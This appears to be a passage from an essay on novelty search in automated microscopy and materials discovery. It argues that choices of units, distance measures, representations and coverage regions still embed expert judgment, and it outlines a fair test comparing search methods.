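Researchers can also require a design to score well on several separate measures. Du and colleagues averaged the predictions of two protein-structure models and checked their DNA designs with predictors that the search had not used. This helps less when the measures are wrong about the same designs. If each of two measures passes 10 percent of bad designs and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of bad designs will pass both. If their errors are always the same, 10 percent will. For models trained on the same public protein structures, the figure is probably somewhere in between.

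## The expert choices that remain when no reward is given

A program that takes one measurement at a time has to choose which candidate to measure next. Unless it chooses at random, it ranks the candidates by a number, even in a novelty search. BEACON measures the candidate with the highest novelty score, which Tang and colleagues call an acquisition function, the same term they use for expected improvement. Curiosity methods maximize a predicted error, and PATHFINDER maximizes a hypervolume improvement.

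The knowledge that goes into a number matters more than having one, since anyone can turn a ranked list into numbers by counting up from the bottom. With loop area, an expert has to say which results are good. Novelty and curiosity remove that decision, but an expert still has to say how to describe a result and how to measure the difference between two descriptions.

### How units change the choice

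Suppose each measurement gives a voltage shift in volts and a surface displacement in nanometers. The only past result is (0, 0), and the program predicts (3, 0) for candidate A and (0, 2) for candidate B. It measures straight-line distance,

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²],

where x is the voltage shift and y the displacement. An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometer, so switching to angstroms multiplies every displacement by ten.

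| Unit of displacement | Candidate A | Candidate B | Distance of A from (0, 0) | Distance of B from (0, 0) | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanometers | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 3 | 2 | A |
| Angstroms | (3, 0) | (0, 20) | 3 | 20 | B |

The sample and the predictions are the same in both rows. Changing the unit gives displacement ten times as much weight, just as changing a weight in a scalarizer would. Keeping the instrument's default units also sets the weights, even if nobody thought about them.

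The distance formula matters as well as the units. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, point out that Lehman and Stanley's "novelty metric" uses squared distances, which don't meet the mathematical definition of a metric. Squaring can reverse a ranking. Suppose one candidate is at distances of 1 and 5 from its two nearest results, and another is 3.5 from both. The second has the larger average distance, 3.5 to 3, but if the distances are squared, the first has the larger average, 13 to 12.25.

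Before a program can find one pair of results more alike than another, somebody has to count some properties more than others. If every possible property counts equally, every pair is equally similar. Suppose a program compares three spectra and treats every possible group of them as a property that its members share. Any two spectra belong together to exactly two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. Satosi Watanabe proved the general version in 1969. It is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

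### Standardization

The usual remedy for arbitrary units is to subtract each quantity's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.5 volts for voltage shifts and 0.5 nanometers for displacements, A is 2 standard deviations from the past result and B is 4. Switching to angstroms leaves B at 4, because the displacement and its standard deviation both grow tenfold.

Standardization assumes that one standard deviation of each quantity matters equally, so a quantity that varies only through noise gets as much weight as one that varies because the material does. It also doesn't correct for duplication, so if a program records the same property in two ways, that property counts twice in the distance.

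It can also hide the size of a discovery. Suppose nine results are 0 and the tenth is 10. The tenth lies just over three standard deviations from the others. If it were 1,000, it would still be the same number of standard deviations away, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the outlier. A scale taken from earlier samples avoids this, but assumes the new sample resembles them.

Standardization also doesn't settle whether to use an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Suppose a program has measured conductivities of 1 and 100 and can next measure a sample predicted at 10 or one at 50. On the ordinary scale, the sample at 50 is farther from its nearest measured value (49, compared with 9 for the other sample). On a logarithmic scale, the sample at 10 is farther (1 power of ten, compared with 0.3). A physicist who expects conductivity to vary over many orders of magnitude would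 probably choose the logarithmic scale, a choice that requires knowledge of the material.

The same problem affects programs that look for rare results instead of distant ones. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, studied it in particle physics, where programs search for unusual collisions. They drew ordinary events from a bell curve centered on 0 and new signals from one centered on 1. Two programs that learned what ordinary events look like picked out the signals reasonably well. The researchers then replaced each value with its percentile among ordinary events. This spread the ordinary events evenly, so none was rarer than any other, and both programs failed.

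They designed this example to be extreme, and they describe the effect on realistic collider data as smaller but not negligible. A third program was unaffected because it compared a mixed sample with a reference sample of ordinary events, but somebody had to supply the reference sample. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a reversible change in how the data are described can make any point look as common or as rare as one likes, even when the program has the true distribution. They conclude that users should state their assumptions about what counts as unusual.

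### Letting a network learn the description

A neural network can learn a description from raw data, so nobody has to write one. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) gives reasons to try this when searching for new sounds: handwritten descriptions require expertise and may miss important relationships, and descriptions from a classifier trained on labeled examples can inherit its biases.

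*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tested AURORA, a program that learns to describe a robot's behavior from sensor data. In an air-hockey task, the hand-designed description was the puck's final position. AURORA's description correlated with that position but also appeared to distinguish different paths to the same area. With a six-legged robot, AURORA found the widest range of final orientations when its description had more than two numbers. Shorter descriptions captured fewer features.

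People still chose the sensor data and the length of the description. Using an autoencoder also assumes that the features worth keeping are those that help reconstruct the data. A small peak adds little to the reconstruction error, so the network may discard it even if it is the most interesting part of the spectrum.

Distances between learned codes are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a network gives a measured spectrum the code 1 and two candidates the codes 0 and 1.9. The first candidate is farther away, at a distance of 1 compared with 0.9. A second network could output the cube of each code and take the cube root before reconstructing the spectrum. It would reconstruct every spectrum as well as the first network, but the codes would now be 1, 0 and about 6.9, and the second candidate would be much farther away. Variational autoencoders restrict how the codes can spread out, which rules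 out some of these changes but not all. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) concludes that straight-line distance between codes is improper for this reason.

One fix is to measure distance through the decoder, the part of the network that turns a code back into a spectrum. The distance between two codes is then the length of the shortest path between them, where length is the total change in the decoded spectrum along the path. Both networks in the example would then give the same distances. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, distances of this kind don't depend on which of the equally good networks training produces. But the method needs a rule for how much two spectra differ, and the network was supposed to make choosing one unnecessary.

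A network can also learn which differences matter for a task. According to *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022), existing methods either ignore the task or need a further score that measures how useful the resulting collection is. That score must also come from somewhere, which is the same regress that a machine-written objective creates.

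### Six choices, from sample to stopping

Raisbeck and colleagues argue that the exploration, variety and final performance of a novelty search all depend on "the beliefs of the practitioner". They quote Lehman and Stanley's own statement that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain". They regard this requirement as a defect because it makes the method hard to separate from the person using it.

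The paper also examines a more general approach, which describes a control program by what it does in a set of situations. Somebody still has to choose the situations and their weights, and two programs could count as different because of a situation that neither ever meets. The paper gets around this by comparing control programs from each one's own perspective. But a spectrum takes no actions, so this solution doesn't carry over to materials.

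Tang and colleagues state their own requirement openly. BEACON's "key assumption" is that the chosen description supports a meaningful comparison of outcomes. For a microscope, an expert has to make at least six choices, roughly in this order:

1. **The search space.** The program can choose only from the places or recipes it receives. The droplet robot, for instance, had no control over temperature.
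2. **The instrument and measurement.** A voltage sweep that stops at 5 volts can't show a domain that switches at 8, however novel its loop would be.
3. **The representation.** A program can describe a result by a whole curve, a few features or a learned code. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) notes that this choice determines the shape of the collection a search produces. For programs that work from images, Kalinin separates the width of the patch, which sets how much of the surroundings the program sees, from the number of pixels used to describe it.
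4. **The distance.** This includes the units, the weights and the formula. Tang and colleagues also allow known properties of the input, such as cost or synthesis route, so that two materials with the same measured behavior can still count as different.
5. **The treatment of noise.** The expert has to decide which differences are real. Bulanadi and colleagues rejected two novelty scores because they rated noisy loops too highly, and a curiosity search needs a similar safeguard against the noise trap.
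6. **The stopping rule.** Stopping after 50 measurements with nothing new may seem cautious, but 50 random measurements have a 60 percent chance of missing a kind of result that occurs at 1 percent of places.

An ordinary search with a scalarizer also requires most of these choices. In novelty search, the expert doesn't have to choose a target, but the representation and distance matter more because they determine what the program looks for. Someone also has to choose the problem first. Bisht and colleagues observe that even in prominent examples of automated discovery, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

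### What coverage measures

Scoring searches by coverage doesn't require anyone to judge which results are good, but someone still has to divide the outcomes into regions, and that choice can determine which search scores higher.

| Search | Results found | Coverage with 2 equal regions | Coverage with 8 equal regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 7.5, 7.6 | 100% | 25% |
| B | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 50% | 50% |

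Search A found both extremes, while search B found more detail in half of the range. Neither number of regions is correct without a reason to value one kind of variety over the other.

BEACON kept its lead when Tang and colleagues changed the number of regions, but they always used regions of equal width. Equal widths make rare outcomes count as much as common ones, which matters in data such as their carbon dioxide uptakes, where most values are small. If 25 regions instead held equal numbers of materials, 100 random measurements would reach about 98 percent of the regions on average, so a novelty search could hardly do better.

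Measuring coverage of structures involves similar choices. Pratiush and colleagues describe one measure that adjusts each image patch to the same average brightness and contrast, then sorts the patches into clusters. In their lead titanate image, in-plane domains are dark and out-of-plane domains are bright, so patches from the middle of a dark domain and the middle of a bright one may look much the same after the adjustment. BEACON also led on their second measure, which uses codes from a variational autoencoder.

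They treat an even spread of measurements across the image as a further, independent sign of good exploration, since their program doesn't use positions. They add that researchers could make such a measure the target of a search. It would then no longer be an independent check.

Most tests of outcome coverage have a deeper problem because they use stored data with complete measurements. Researchers can repeat such tests easily and compare methods on the same sample. But they may choose a distance or scalarizer that suits results they have already seen, and the data can't contain anything the original measurement missed.

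Success on familiar tests may not predict success on new ones. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) tested 105 versions of a language-model microscope controller on 53 tasks, then trained a statistical model to predict which versions would pass. The model ranked a success above a failure 78 percent of the time on tasks it had seen, but only 55 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks, where guessing would give 50. The controllers carried out instructions rather than searching for novelty, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the best method on a well-known lead titanate film may not be the best on another material.

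### A fair test

None of the microscope studies shows whether a search without a target leads to more discoveries than a good alternative. Testing this would require samples that neither the developers nor the experts had studied. An independent group could supply several materials, and the developers would finalize their software before seeing them. Using one sample for both training and testing would not be enough. Kalinin acknowledges that some image patches in his training and test data came from overlapping neighborhoods, which makes prediction easier than on a new specimen.

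Several experts would then work independently, each writing a scalarizer for the ordinary search and choosing a representation and distance for the novelty search. This would show how much the results depend on the expert. If five scalarizers led to very different discoveries but five distances led to similar ones, novelty search would have made the expert's choice less critical.

The comparison should also include random sampling and an evenly spaced grid. Every method would get the same instrument time, number of measurements and hours of expert help, including preparation. Measurements can alter a sample, so each method would need its own randomly assigned area.

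A different group of experts would judge the results without knowing which method had found them. The organizers could include repeated spectra to check each expert's consistency, and known instrument faults to see who mistakes them for discoveries. Laboratories would then repeat the promising measurements on fresh samples, preferably with another instrument, and search the literature for earlier reports. The main score would be the number of findings confirmed as new, reported alongside the number of false alarms.

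Expert judgment should not be the only way to confirm a result. Bisht and colleagues recall that Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry in 1982, when accepted theory ruled it out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize for discovering quasicrystals. A test could guard against such mistakes by following up a random sample of the results experts dismissed.

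The test would have to be large because discoveries are rare. If novelty search led to a confirmed finding in 30 percent of areas and random sampling in 15 percent, the researchers would need about 120 areas per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. At half an hour per run, each method would take 60 hours of microscope time, not counting the time needed to confirm findings. A quicker first test could use samples in which the independent group had hidden a few rare particles. It would measure whether a program finds unusual things, but not whether it finds things that nobody knew about.

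### Why moving the expertise can still help

An expert may find it easier to say how results differ than which one to look for. Tang and colleagues note that early in a project, scientists often know how to compare outcomes before they know how to sort them into meaningful categories. A general distance measure may also be easier to reuse. For example, a rule for comparing whole hysteresis loops can be applied to another ferroelectric film, whereas Kalinin's energy band suits a particular set of nanoparticles.

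A poor distance measure may also do less harm than a poor target. In an extended version of the earlier example, the candidates are A at (3, 0) and others with no voltage shift and every displacement from 0 to 2 nanometers. The program predicts perfectly and scores each candidate by its distance from the nearest past result. If displacement is in angstroms, the program first measures displacements of 20, 10, 5 and 15. The other remaining candidates are then at most 2.5 from a past result, and A is farther away, so the program measures A next. The poor choice of units delays A by four measurements. A search for the largest displacement would provide no reason to measure A, because its displacement is 0.

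The delay can still be too long. In picometers, a thousand times smaller than nanometers, the program would take 512 measurements before it reached A, more than the 200 in a typical run. If the distance left out the voltage shift, the program would treat A as a copy of the first result and never target it.

An expert can more easily correct a distance that gives too much weight to a trivial difference than one that leaves out a feature that matters. Too much weight on a trivial difference fills the collection with results that look alike, so the expert can see the repetition and change the weights. If a feature is left out, the expert has no such sign that results are missing. An expert who is unsure whether a feature matters therefore has a reason to include it.

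However, each added quantity multiplies the number of regions, and 200 measurements soon can't cover them. A general distance is most useful when the experimenter can make many measurements and doesn't yet know what to look for. Someone who needs a laser material with a specific emission wavelength already has a target, and a search for variety would use most of its measurements on other colors.
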